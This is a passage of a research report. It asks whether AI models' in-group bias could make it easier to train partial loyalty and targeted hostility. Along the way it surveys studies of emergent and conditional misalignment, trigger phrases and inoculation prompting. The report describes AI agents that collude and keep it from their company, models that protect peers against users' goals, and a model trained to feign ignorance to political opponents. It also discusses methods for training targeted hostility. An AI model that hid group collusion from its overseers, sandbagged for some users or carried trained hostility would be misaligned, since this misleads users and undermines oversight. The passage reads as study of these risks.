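The reprimand worked best in 14 of the 15 models. Chen takes this as evidence that agents conform to what their group does, since a reprimand shows the group's position. In the stronger models, the victim still gave the offenders almost nothing, whatever the group did. A principal that treated its AI badly might therefore lose the AI's support for a long time, at least if the AI kept a record of the treatment.

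Hostile treatment by the other group is more relevant to partial loyalty, since a target may well fight back. It had no consistent effect on favoritism, though we might expect it to bring the group closer together. Favoritism rose by 2.4 points in GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 in GPT-5.1.

With only two groups, almost no agent said it would leave, but leaving would have meant joining the persecutors. So Chen added a neutral third group and let agents give up 3 of their 10 points to move. All the agents running on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra left, as did 30 to 72 percent of those on several other models. On some of these models, no agent had earlier said it intended to leave. Between 82 and 100 percent of those who left joined the neutral group. In the calm version of the experiment, no agents left on 13 of the 15 models.

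An agent that is loyal only because of group bias may therefore abandon its side when the enemy retaliates, if it has another group to join. A trainer could remove that option, but then the agent's apparent loyalty would be weak evidence of what it would do if the option appeared.

Chen also tested how agents treat an insider who misbehaves, which is relevant if the principal is a single person. When a member of the agent's group was caught cheating, agents in 14 of the 15 models gave that member almost no points, and nearly all of them gave up a point to disavow the cheater publicly. They treated the rest of the group as before. If the group excused the cheating, however, the share of agents that gave up a point to disavow the cheater fell to 44 percent for GPT-4.1 and 8 percent for o3. Among the Claude models, Haiku 4.5 always did so, Sonnet 5.5 rarely did, and Opus 5.5 never did. In many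 models, favoritism toward an insider evidently depends on the insider's conduct, though the group's approval of misconduct can soften their response.

### Changing sides

Agents that nobody had mistreated were usually reluctant to leave. Another of Chen's experiments had three groups of four agents, one rich, one poor and one in between. After ten rounds, every agent could move to another group for free and keep its own wealth. Agents faced this choice 2,304 times. In eight of the 15 models, no agents moved, and in six more, at most 10 percent did. Even the poor agents mostly stayed, and typically explained that the other members had returned their support.

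An invitation from the richest other group had a very different effect, depending on the model:

| Model | Agents that accepted the invitation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 93% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 | about half |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-luna, GPT-5.6-terra, o3, o4-mini | 0–3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 | 0–2% |

Among the OpenAI models, those that refused were also the ones whose favoritism grew most with history, so a good record with the group seems to keep them loyal. But whether stronger models are more loyal may depend on the setting. In the experiment with a neutral third group, 24 to 80 percent of agents that nobody had persecuted left when they had a standing invitation.

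Agents that refuse to leave their group may still favor a new one after being moved. Whatever an agent had chosen, Chen then showed it versions of the future in which it had joined another group. The agent divided points between two strangers, one with its old group's label and one with its new group's. Agents favored the new label in 14 of the 15 models. In the most striking case, GPT-5.6-terra, agents almost never accepted the invitation to move, but after a scripted move they favored the new group's stranger by 9.8 points out of 10. Agents' stated loyalties did not reliably match how they divided the points. In terra, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini, 79 to 89 percent of agents still said they preferred the old group, even as their points went to the new one.

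Relationships with known individuals survived the move better, but only in some models. Agents running on GPT-5.6-luna, GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.4, o3 and Astra kept rewarding old companions who had been good to them, while treating strangers from the old group as outsiders. Terra, o4-mini and the GPT-4 models stopped favoring their old companions too.

In-group bias therefore depends on the model's current identity. An agent that favors Blue because of its label will favor Gold when someone changes that label, just as a one-line persona can make a model write as a liberal or a conservative. The bias alone doesn't bind a model to one principal. Fine-tuning might fix the identity more firmly, but Chen's experiments don't test that, because the labels and the history were both in the prompt.

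Some capable models stay with individuals who have treated them well, which is more promising evidence for a trainer who wants partial loyalty. A principal who relied on this would have to keep treating the AI well and make sure it remembered.

### Peers and superiors

All these attachments are also to equals. Chen's agents share points with other players, and Soffer and colleagues' models compare their answers with those of other participants. Nobody in either study gives orders, as a principal does. An AI could side with its peers on every question of fairness or fact and still not obey anyone.

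Attachment to peers can work against the people in charge. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents banded together during a test, some took risks for the group, and none alerted the company. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the models tested sometimes protected another model, even against the goals their users had given them. The cause is uncertain. According to Fortune (2026), researchers who studied this behavior thought it might reflect a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity".

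A trainer might try to get around this by presenting the principal as the leader of the model's group. None of the controlled experiments here included a leader, so they can't show whether favoritism toward equals would turn into obedience. Soffer and colleagues note that developers' published guidelines cover whose instructions a model should follow in some detail, but leave open how much weight it should give to another AI's answer. Developers already train models to follow instructions, which is a more direct route to faithfulness to a principal and probably a better starting point than in-group bias. If the bias helps a trainer at all, it may help more with hostility to the target, the other half of partial loyalty.

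## Does existing group bias make hostility to a chosen target easier to instil?

Nobody has shown that existing group bias makes hostility to a chosen target easier to instil. A small set of examples can change a model's attitudes on many subjects at once, and some of that change seems to come from the model taking on characters it could already play. But in the closest thing to a direct test, a model trained to side with like-minded people barely did so on new topics. No study found for this report compares a group label with a meaningless cue, which would settle the question.

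### What would "easier" look like?

Fine-tuning can teach a model to behave differently when a cue is present. For a partially loyal AI, the cue would be that someone belongs to the target group. In-group bias helps the trainer only if it is easier to train hostility to that cue than to an arbitrary one, such as the word "Tuesday" in a message.

If existing group bias makes hostility to a chosen target easier to instil, a model should need fewer examples to learn it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on a finding by Lovering and colleagues, who could predict how much a feature of the text influences a model's decisions from how easy the feature is to extract after pretraining and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning provides. A feature that is already easy to extract should presumably need less evidence. Group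 membership is plausibly such a feature, since models write differently about "us" and "them" and respond even to meaningless labels such as Blue and Gold, but many other features of a prompt are easy to extract too.

The hostility should also carry over to groups that the trainer never mentioned. Suppose a model learns to be hostile to Gold when it belongs to Blue. If it has learned a rule about outsiders, it should also be hostile to Tilon when a prompt places it in Kappa. If it has only learned to dislike Gold, it should show no such hostility to Tilon.

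Finally, the training should work through internal patterns that the model had beforehand. Blocking those patterns should then weaken the hostility or prevent it.

Some of these predictions can hold while others fail. A model might learn hostility to a famous enemy from very few examples because its pretraining data contains a lot of abuse of that enemy, even if the model has no general concept of an out-group.

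### Fruit, films and political parties

The closest direct test comes from SPAR, a mentorship program for AI safety research, and is described in the LessWrong write-up *Helping Friends Harming Foes*. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to treat users differently depending on whether they shared its taste in fruit. For example, the prompt gave the model a strong liking for limes and revealed what the user thought of them. They chose fruit because safety training could have interfered with a more political subject.

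In one experiment, a model learned to agree with users' opinions on politics or language technology if they shared its taste in fruit, and to contradict them if they didn't. It did this well on new questions of the same kind. When the researchers switched to philosophy questions and to tastes in film, the trained model's agreement with either kind of user did not differ significantly from the original model's.

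This was a demanding test because the subjects of the questions and of the preferences changed together, so the researchers can't tell which change was responsible for the result. The model may also have learned something simpler than they intended. As they describe the prompts, the model always liked the fruit, so a user's dislike alone showed that a contradiction was due. The model didn't have to compare the user's taste with its own or represent anything like a side.

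Another version of the training had three contradicting examples for every agreeing one. The table shows how often the model agreed with users on the philosophy questions.

| | Users who shared its taste | Users who didn't | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.5% | 72.0% | 11.5 |
| After unbalanced training | 69.0% | 67.0% | 2.0 |

The model became less agreeable to everyone, and its agreement fell most with like-minded users. The first row shows that, before any training, the model already agreed more often with people who shared the taste the prompt had given it, which is the kind of bias the conjecture relies on. There were only 100 questions for each kind of user, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the training had built on this bias, the mostly hostile examples should have widened the gap, but they nearly closed it. However, this version of the model never learned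 selective agreement even on the original topics, so the result shows how the training can fail rather than how successfully trained hostility would behave.

In the other SPAR experiment, which was about helpfulness, the model learned to answer exam questions for users who shared its taste or were described only by unrelated facts, and to hedge or refuse when the user's taste conflicted with its own. This did carry over weakly to political parties. In one example, the prompt described the model as a strong supporter of the Democratic party and the user as a Republican. The user asked which of four numbers was the smallest prime ending in 5. The model considered the right answer, expressed a series of doubts, and finally said it didn't know.

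The hedging appeared when the prompt named the user's party, but not when it only described the user in terms associated with Republicans. The researchers judged this result by reading examples and give no rates, so it is unclear how much more often the model hedged with opponents than with allies. Still, it is the best available evidence that a trained bias can extend to a group that was not in the training examples. The behavior is closer to withholding help than to attacking someone, although feigning ignorance is more harmful than refusing openly because the user may not notice it.

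The researchers also had trouble getting hostile examples. The same model wrote them, and it produced usable text 95.4 percent of the time when it had to agree with a user about politics, but only 39.0 percent of the time when it had to contradict one about language technology. The comparison isn't clean, because the subjects differed as well as the behavior. But the researchers found that contradicting users went against the model's existing tendencies. The strongest tendency they encountered was to please users, which most chatbots acquire in later training and which a trainer would have to overcome to instil hostility.

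### When a few answers bring a whole outlook with them

Other experiments have found much stronger transfer from material that looks equally harmless. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model to name only Israeli dishes, and its answers to political questions became partisan. This training was also about food, but unlike a taste for limes, a national cuisine can suggest a person's loyalties, because it belongs to a particular people with well-known allies and enemies.

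Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, studied this kind of transfer in more detail. They wrote 200 economics questions and answered each from the right and from the left in dry academic prose. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the right-leaning answers moved its views rightward on most of the other subjects they tested, including criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning answers moved them leftward. Even its answers about food and vacations shifted a little. Its answers to questions with no political meaning, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

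Some of these models also became hostile to groups. Graham and colleagues asked open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?", which don't invite an extreme answer, and the original GPT-4.1 never gave one. The model trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28 percent of the time, and a model trained on the musical tastes of a conservative country fan did so 51 percent of the time. Neither training set contained any abuse.

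This result suggests that hostility is easy to instil, but in-group bias probably did not produce it. The highest rate, 69 percent, came from a model trained on false claims about food safety, a topic with no obvious side. That model seems to have become willing to endorse almost anything presented as a challenge to the mainstream, whether from the left or the right. So a model can become hostile to groups without first taking a side.

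Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers and then answers as that person on other subjects. This would fit their finding that the shift became weaker when they rewrote the economics answers in the usual chatbot style with the same content. It would also fit the result for a model trained on the opinions of a snobbish classical music lover, which moved right on some subjects but left on the environment, as such a person might. But this can't explain all of the transfer, because models trained on right-wing answers also became more likely to turn right at a fork in the road, which looks like a mere association between words.

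If the explanation is broadly correct, it also suggests why the fruit experiment did so much worse. In human writing, opinions about taxes go together with opinions about crime, so a model trained to express the first is likely to express the second too, but few other opinions go together with liking limes. Existing associations would then help a trainer if the training text already places the principal and the target in opposing camps, as in the tweet experiment, where the rival party became "they" without any prompting. They would be little help to a company that wanted its AI to be hostile to one small competitor.

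This explanation does not easily account for a result on sports loyalties. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of a Qwen model, each on about 100 answers to a question about its favorite team. One copy's answers named teams from the American South, and the other's named teams from coastal states. Terry expected the southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. Instead, both copies' political answers changed in similar ways, with no consistent shift toward conservative or liberal positions. For example, both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion.

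Fandom is about as tribal as harmless training data can be, so this failure is notable. But each copy learned to call dozens of teams its favorite, including rivals, which no real fan would do. The models also became somewhat incoherent, and one explained a view on abortion by talking about taco ingredients. Terry suggests they may have learned only to state opinions boldly, or that some of the change was noise.

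The choice of model probably matters too. When Graham and colleagues repeated the economics experiment on Gemma-3 12B, an open-weight model closer in size to SPAR's, the rightward shift was about a fifth as large as in GPT-4.1 and the leftward shift about half as large. A stronger model might therefore have generalised the fruit rule further.

Another result from Graham and colleagues suggests that a model's existing leaning may do more to make a trained attitude last than to make it quick to learn, though this is only weak evidence because it comes from one pair of models. Language models typically lean left, but training GPT-4.1 on economics alone shifted it about as far right as left, so its starting point made neither shift much easier. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the leftward shift remained significant in all ten political categories, and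 the rightward shift in only two.

A larger gap between these results and partial loyalty is that the economics training gave the model one outlook, which it applied regardless of who was asking. A partially loyal AI has to treat people differently depending on who they are. SPAR tried to teach this, with much less success.

### Does fine-tuning reuse what was already there?

The best evidence for reuse comes from research on emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) examined a model's internals before the harmful training to find out why training on bad advice in one area makes a model harmful in others.

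As a language model processes each word, it holds a list of numbers, called its state, that represents what it has computed so far. The list has 5,120 numbers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model Nadaf used, so each possible state is a point in a 5,120-dimensional space. A subspace is a small part of that space made up of a few directions and their combinations, much as a tabletop is a flat part of a room. If a subspace carries information about who is speaking, moving the state within it changes the model's representation of the speaker and leaves most other information unchanged.

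To find such a subspace, Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the internal state reflected the model's representation of the speaker. The four most important directions of difference were similar across four unrelated subjects, including code and sports. The subspaces they formed overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces.

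Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this subspace from its internal state at every step:

new state = old state − the part of the old state that lies in the subspace

Removing the pattern cut the model's rate of misaligned answers on a broad set of questions from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5 percent. Nadaf also added the pattern to the original model, without any harmful training, and misalignment rose to as much as 45.4 percent.

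This is strong evidence that, in this model, broad misalignment uses something that existed before the harmful training. But the subspace was defined by contrasting a reckless speaker with a cautious one, not "us" with "them", so the result concerns harmful personas rather than group bias. A trainer who wanted an AI to harm a target might benefit from an existing harmful character, but nothing in that character would make the AI spare the principal.

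Removing the subspace also eliminated the behavior the model was supposed to learn, with its rate of bad advice in the area it had trained on falling from 90 percent to zero. Nadaf can't tell whether the procedure removed something specific to misalignment or the model's general ability to play a bad character. Both results also depend on the same ratings of how aligned the answers were, which adds to the uncertainty. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after training, misalignment fell by about a third, so the finished model either had other ways to express it or was less sensitive to this kind of removal.

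Nadaf's model had already been through instruction tuning, so the subspace could have come from human text or from later training. A study of a different model suggests that at least some of this structure comes from human text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examined saved copies of OLMo-3-7B from throughout pretraining. The researchers looked for directions corresponding to four traits, including evil and rudeness, and found usable ones within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. Adding these early directions to the finished, instruction-tuned model still made it show the corresponding traits.

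The early directions were rough, with a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, where 1 would mean the same direction. Later training refined them without replacing them, and the stages meant to make the model well behaved mostly weakened the traits. So a trainer who wants a nasty character doesn't have to build one, because the model learns it early from human writing and later training doesn't remove it.

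The evidence that group bias has a similarly durable structure is weaker. Prama and colleagues, who studied the connections behind "we" and "they" sentences, also fine-tuned the models on the complete works of Shakespeare, a text unrelated to the identities in their prompts, and checked whether the most important connections stayed the same. Llama-2 kept only 2 percent of its top 300 connections for favoring "us", and GPT-2 Large kept 10 percent of its top 300 for disparaging "them". Llama-3 kept about half of each, and the smallest GPT-2 kept around 90 percent.

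If unrelated training can rearrange the bias this much, it doesn't look like a stable component that a trainer could direct at a chosen target. But a ranking can exaggerate such changes. If thousands of connections matter about equally, the top 300 can change while the model behaves much as before. Nobody has adapted Nadaf's test of harmful personas to group bias by finding an "us versus them" subspace in advance and checking whether hostility can form without it.

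### Ease and confinement pull against each other

Suppose that such a structure does exist and that training reuses it. Hostility would then be easier to instil but harder to confine, and a simple formula shows why:

hostility to a group = shared push × how much of an outsider the group seems + what the model learned about that group alone

The shared push is how far the training has strengthened the model's general hostility to outsiders. Suppose training produces 5 points of hostility toward the target. The target seems entirely an outsider (a value of 1), and an uninvolved group seems mostly an outsider (0.6). If 4 of the 5 points come from the shared push, the uninvolved group gets 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points of unintended hostility. If only 1 point does, it gets 0.6 points. So the more of the hostility toward the target comes from strengthening the existing bias, the more hostility reaches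 uninvolved groups.

Something like this happens with political opinions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four small models on one political topic at a time and recorded which of their neurons (the small units that do much of a network's processing) changed most. About 4.35 percent of neurons were general, meaning they changed strongly whatever the topic, and about 0.65 percent were specific to one topic. When the researchers copied the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning model into the original, its views moved right on every topic. Copying the activity of neurons specific to one topic mostly affected its views on that topic.

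Zhang and colleagues then froze the general neurons during training. The model still shifted as much on the trained topic and shifted less on the others. They describe this as a 20 percent reduction, but in their results for Llama-3.1-8B, the average shift on other topics fell from 0.63 to 0.42, a drop of 0.21 points, or about a third. Freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't help.

So the tension isn't absolute, at least for opinions, because these models learned the intended view just as well without changing most of the shared neurons. But about two thirds of the spread remained. The training data was also plentiful, so the experiment can't show whether the shared neurons would have mattered more if examples had been scarce. That matters here because in-group bias is supposed to speed up learning.

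Nadaf's results are less favorable to a trainer who wants to confine the effect, because blocking the shared structure stopped the narrow harm along with the broad harm. But the methods differed. Zhang and colleagues prevented certain weights from changing, whereas Nadaf altered the model's internal state. When Nadaf instead kept the weight changes out of the subspace, the misalignment rate stayed almost the same (26.6 percent). Harmful conduct may also depend on a shared character more than political opinions do. Someone with conservative views on crime and liberal views on immigration is easier to imagine than someone who gives ruinous medical advice and is otherwise kind.

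A trainer might try to avoid the tension by teaching the model that only the target falls under its general concept of an enemy. Chen's agents did something similar when they favored whichever group their label assigned them to, but there were only two groups, and the prompt told the agents who belonged to each. Restricting the concept to one target among thousands of possible outsiders is much harder, and SPAR's model struggled even to recognize a Republican when the prompt didn't identify the person as one.

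### The comparison nobody has run

A direct test would train copies of one model to show the same behavior in response to different cues. The behavior could be harmless, such as giving curt answers, since the question is how easily the model learns whom to treat badly. For one copy, the cue would be that the user belongs to a group opposed to the model's own. For another, it would be an arbitrary detail that is just as common in the examples and just as easy to notice. The result could be a single number:

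advantage of the group cue = examples needed with the arbitrary cue ÷ examples needed with the group cue

If the model needed 400 examples for the arbitrary cue and 100 for the group cue, the advantage would be 4. A value near 1 would mean that the bias doesn't reduce the number of examples the trainer needs.

A further copy of the model should see the users' group labels but have no group of its own. Otherwise, the model might learn faster only because "Gold" is a more memorable cue than a mention of Tuesday. The in-group matters only if the model learns faster when it belongs to Blue than when it has no group.

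Arbitrary cues would probably also work well as triggers for hostility. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that an arbitrary token can trigger step-by-step reasoning in a base model if it replaces an existing cue in the training data. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, found that a phrase unrelated to the harmful behavior can trigger it, and that rewordings of the phrase often work too. In a different kind of model, *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) found that a trigger related in meaning to its target worked no better than an unrelated one. None of these studies measured how few examples each kind of cue needs, but their results suggest that a large advantage for cues based on existing group bias is less likely than one might expect.

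Researchers could use the same models to test whether the hostility follows a rule about outsiders. After training a Blue model to be curt with Gold, they could tell it that it now belongs to Gold. If it became curt with Blue, it would have learned to treat outsiders badly, whereas if it stayed curt with Gold, it would have learned hostility to Gold specifically. A trainer would prefer the second result, because a model that treats outsiders badly would turn against the principal as soon as someone changed its group.

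If in-group bias is what makes hostility easier to train, the advantage should also be clearly larger in a model prone to favoritism, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, than in one that mostly resists it, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

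## Does trained hostility stay on its target?

Trained hostility probably doesn't stay exactly on its target. Training can make a model's bad behavior depend on context, so that the model behaves well most of the time. But the bad behavior tends to appear whenever a prompt resembles the training examples, and those prompts may not match the group the trainer had in mind.

Suppose a trainer wants an AI to be unhelpful to members of one political party. The AI might also become unhelpful to other groups, such as immigrants or members of another party. It might misbehave whenever politics comes up, even with a historian who belongs to no party. Or it might do things to party members that the trainer never taught it, such as giving them dangerous medical advice. Preventing one of these kinds of spillover could still leave the others.

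No known study has trained a model to be hostile to one group and then measured all three. The evidence comes from research on human prejudice, from attempts to remove bias from models, and from models trained to do harm in one narrow setting.

### Prejudice in people

People who dislike one out-group tend to dislike others, a pattern that psychologists call generalized prejudice. *Generalized Prejudice* (2016), a handbook chapter, describes a 1946 study by Hartley, whose participants rated how much distance they would keep from 39 social groups and from three that didn't exist, such as "Pireneans". Participants who wanted more distance from the real groups also tended to want more distance from the invented ones. They couldn't have had bad experiences with groups that didn't exist, so some people must have a general tendency to dislike out-groups. According to the chapter, a single underlying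 factor accounts for more than half of the differences between people in their attitudes toward immigrants, women, and gay, old, overweight or disabled people.

A large American study found a somewhat weaker link. Dolan (2025), in *Political conservatism increasingly linked to generalized prejudice in the United States*, describes an analysis by the psychologists Gordon Hodson and Hanna Puffer of surveys of nearly 22,000 people from five presidential election years. Respondents rated their feelings toward Black people, illegal immigrants, gay people and feminists from 0 to 100. The average correlation between these ratings rose from about 0.30 in 2004 to 0.43 in 2020. If one general tendency produced all the correlation and affected each attitude equally, it would account for about 30 percent of the variation in each attitude in 2004 and 43 percent in 2020. The rest would be noise or feelings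 specific to each group.

Some prejudices were also more closely linked than others. From 2012 on, hostility to gay people and hostility to feminists were more strongly correlated than a single general tendency toward prejudice could explain, and so were hostility to Black people and hostility to immigrants. *The Structure of Prejudice and Its Relation to Party Preferences in Belgium* mentions a similar result from Norway, where attitudes toward older immigrant groups formed one cluster and attitudes toward newer ones another.

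These correlations don't show what would happen if someone taught a person to dislike one more group. Research on changing attitudes suggests that the dislike would spread, but mostly to similar people. In *Generalization Effects in Evaluative Conditioning*, people learned to like or dislike single members of fictitious groups, and the attitude carried over to other members and to the group as a whole. Training hostility to one politician might therefore produce hostility to the whole party. *Secondary Transfer Effect of Contact* used German surveys and found that when contact with one out-group reduced people's prejudice against it, their prejudice against some other out-groups fell too, but only if those groups were similar to the first in stereotype, status or stigma. But increases in prejudice may not spread in the same way.

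Psychologists also disagree about whether generalized prejudice is about "us" and "them". *Generalized Prejudice* suggests that it may instead reflect a concern for social order. Most of the groups in these studies have low status. Women and overweight people who score high on generalized prejudice also look down on their own groups, which a preference for "us" can't easily explain. If models have learned this pattern from human writing, hostility toward a marginalized target would spread mainly to other marginalized groups, while hostility toward a powerful rival might spread much less, or to different groups.

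### Removing one bias can change others

If a model's biases share internal structure, removing one of them should affect the rest. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested this with four techniques on ten models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Two techniques identify the direction in a model's internal state that separates, for example, "He is" from "She is", and subtract it. One subtracts it in a single layer and the other in the last five. A third technique edits some of the model's weights, and the simplest only changes the prompt, by adding a request to avoid bias. Each time, the researchers targeted one kind of bias (race, religion, gender or profession) and then measured all four.

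Each test item gave the model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and possible sentences to follow it, including one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The main measure was

stereotype score = items where the model finds the stereotype more likely than its opposite ÷ all items × 100

An unbiased model would score 50. The techniques sometimes reduced the bias they targeted, but they often increased another bias or made the model less coherent. These side effects were sometimes worse than the original problem. The results for religion are the least reliable because only 78 items covered it, so a single changed answer moves the score by 1.3 points.

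Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, also found side effects, but these were mostly improvements. They fine-tuned models to predict similar next words for prompts that differed only in a word for the kind of person described. Although they trained only on gender and race, bias scores also improved for nationality, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. Across all categories, BERT's score fell from 60.5 to 51.9, close to the ideal. TinyBERT's fell from 58.2 to 46.2, a slight preference for the opposite of the stereotypes.

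Lan and colleagues think different social biases are probably correlated inside models. The training may instead have taught the models to pay less attention to any word that describes a person. That would reduce all of these biases at once, even if they were otherwise unrelated.

Both studies found that changing one bias affects others, but they disagree about the direction. Training a model to be hostile to one group might therefore change how it treats other groups, and it would be hard to predict whether that treatment would get better or worse. The studies are only indirect evidence about hostility, because they removed bias instead of adding it, and a model can associate nurses with women without being hostile to anyone. All the models were also small, and BERT dates from 2018.

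### The poisoned fish recipes

Experiments that train a model to do harm in only one setting are closer to what a trainer would attempt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) built recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. One recipe for baked cod called for a tablespoon of crushed oleander leaves. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10, 20 or 30 percent of the recipes were poisonous. Fish stands in for the target, since the examples show the model harming people who ask about fish and helping everyone else.

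The researchers then asked the models eight questions unrelated to recipes, each in an ordinary version and a sea-themed version. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to three of these questions after training on the 20 percent mixture.

| Question | Ordinary version | Sea-themed version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make money quickly (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Which historical figures to invite to a (seafood) dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
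| What to do when bored on a road trip (on a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |

These rates are low, and the lowest reflects only a few answers. Still, the sea-themed versions did worse on average across the eight questions, in both models and with every mixture.

The model had learned a broader condition than the examples required. Its behavior spread to a similar situation, in which a bored person on a fishing trip hadn't asked how to cook anything. It also spread from poisoned recipes to other acts, such as giving bad advice about money or boredom. According to Dubiński and colleagues, models in this state show the full range of emergent misalignment, including extreme views and deception on subjects unrelated to the training.

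It is harder to tell whether the new acts are worse than the trained ones, because advice to poison someone's dinner is already about as harmful as advice can be. The escalation is clearer in the original insecure-code models, which were trained to write unsafe programs and then also praised Nazis.

The equivalent for partial loyalty would be a model that was trained to mislead members of an opposition party but gave harmful advice to anyone who mentioned the party. That could include a journalist, a pollster or one of the principal's own staff preparing a briefing.

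The safe recipes only partly confined the harm. Dubiński and colleagues' detailed results show some misalignment on ordinary questions at higher shares of poisonous recipes, especially in GPT-4.1, although they describe the models as showing none. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even when only 10 percent of the recipes were poisonous. Adding more hostile examples to strengthen the hostility may therefore also spread it more widely.

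### Triggers that nobody chose

Conditional misalignment can also depend on details much less meaningful than the sea. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, the models seemed almost normal on ordinary questions. But with 20 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time if the prompt told it to format its answer as Python code, even though the questions were still about things like boredom and gender roles.

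Another of their experiments shows how hard it can be to predict what will trigger unwanted behavior in a model. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Earlier work had shown that such training could make a model claim to be Hitler when told to answer in the same unusual format as the 90 examples. To prevent that, they used inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the unwanted behavior look like obedience. Here, the instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying.

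Without the inoculation instruction, seven of the ten resulting models called themselves Hitler in at most 1 percent of answers, compared with 31 percent for models trained without inoculation. The inoculated models almost always called themselves Hitler when given the instruction. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying had no effect on some models but led others to call themselves Hitler in up to 90 percent of answers. Even telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters often led them to do so.

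An instruction with the opposite meaning worked as a trigger, presumably because it used many of the same words. Ordering a partially loyal AI never to mistreat its target could likewise set off the mistreatment, because the order would name the target and the name alone might be enough.

But the trigger isn't always this broad. When the researchers used a different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known person from the 20th century might, the model returned to the Hitler persona only after prompts very close to that one. Two training runs with the same purpose can therefore produce triggers that differ greatly in breadth, and a trainer might not know how broad the trigger is until they test the model.

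### Does the harm fade with distance?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a way to predict where harmful behavior will appear. Before any harmful training, they recorded a model's internal state as it read the training prompts and as it read 822 prompts from real users. They averaged the states for the training prompts and calculated, for each user prompt,

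distance = 1 − cosine similarity between the prompt's state and the average training state

The distance is 0 if the two states point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, and had GPT-5.4 rate how evil the fine-tuned model's answers to the user prompts were.

The farther a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the answer tended to be. Across twelve combinations of model and training data, the average correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased. For the original models, it was only −0.07. So the way a model represents prompts before harmful training roughly indicates which prompts will get more harmful answers afterward.

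The relationship between distance and score is probably weaker for any single prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between prompts. For the training sets that consisted of advice, the closest prompts were also the most open-ended, and open-ended questions leave more room for harmful answers. The insecure code training set showed the same pattern without this problem.

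Li and colleagues argue that their results count against explaining emergent misalignment as the adoption of a general evil persona. When they told four of the original models to be evil, harmfulness had almost no relationship with distance on average (−0.08). When they put eight examples of evil answers in the prompt, harmfulness increased with distance (0.43). In fine-tuned versions of the same models, harmfulness fell with distance (−0.75 on average). If fine-tuning just made the models adopt an evil persona, we would expect the persona to appear everywhere, as it more or less did with the prompts.

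The averages hide large differences between models, though. When the models were told to be evil, the correlation was −0.66 in Olmo and 0.69 in Gemma. Telling Olmo to be evil produced the same pattern as fine-tuning it.

Another test on Olmo provides a better argument against a single evil persona. Li and colleagues took a copy trained on bad medical advice and removed the internal direction most associated with its misaligned answers, which cut its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 percent. When they removed the corresponding direction from a copy trained on insecure code, that copy's rate rose to 15.3 percent. If both copies had taken on the same character in the same way, removing either direction should have lowered the rate.

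This seems to conflict with Nadaf's finding that blocking a pre-existing pattern for reckless speakers prevented misalignment. But Nadaf's study used one model and a different method, and the two accounts may explain different things. A model could have a harmful character available and take it on more often when a prompt is closer to the training examples. The character would then determine what the model does, which would explain why a bored angler gets harmful advice instead of a poisoned recipe. Distance alone does not explain that. Dubiński and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe models as learning "conditional personas".

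Distance also poorly predicts how small changes in wording affect the answer. Paraphrasing a question or adding a few random tokens to the end often changed how evil the answer was, but the correlation with distance was never stronger than −0.23. A measure that Li and colleagues fitted to the fine-tuned model's own answers did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. However, a trainer can't calculate it until after the harmful training, so beforehand they could estimate which topics the hostility would spread to but not which phrasings would trigger it.

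### DeepSeek and politically sensitive groups

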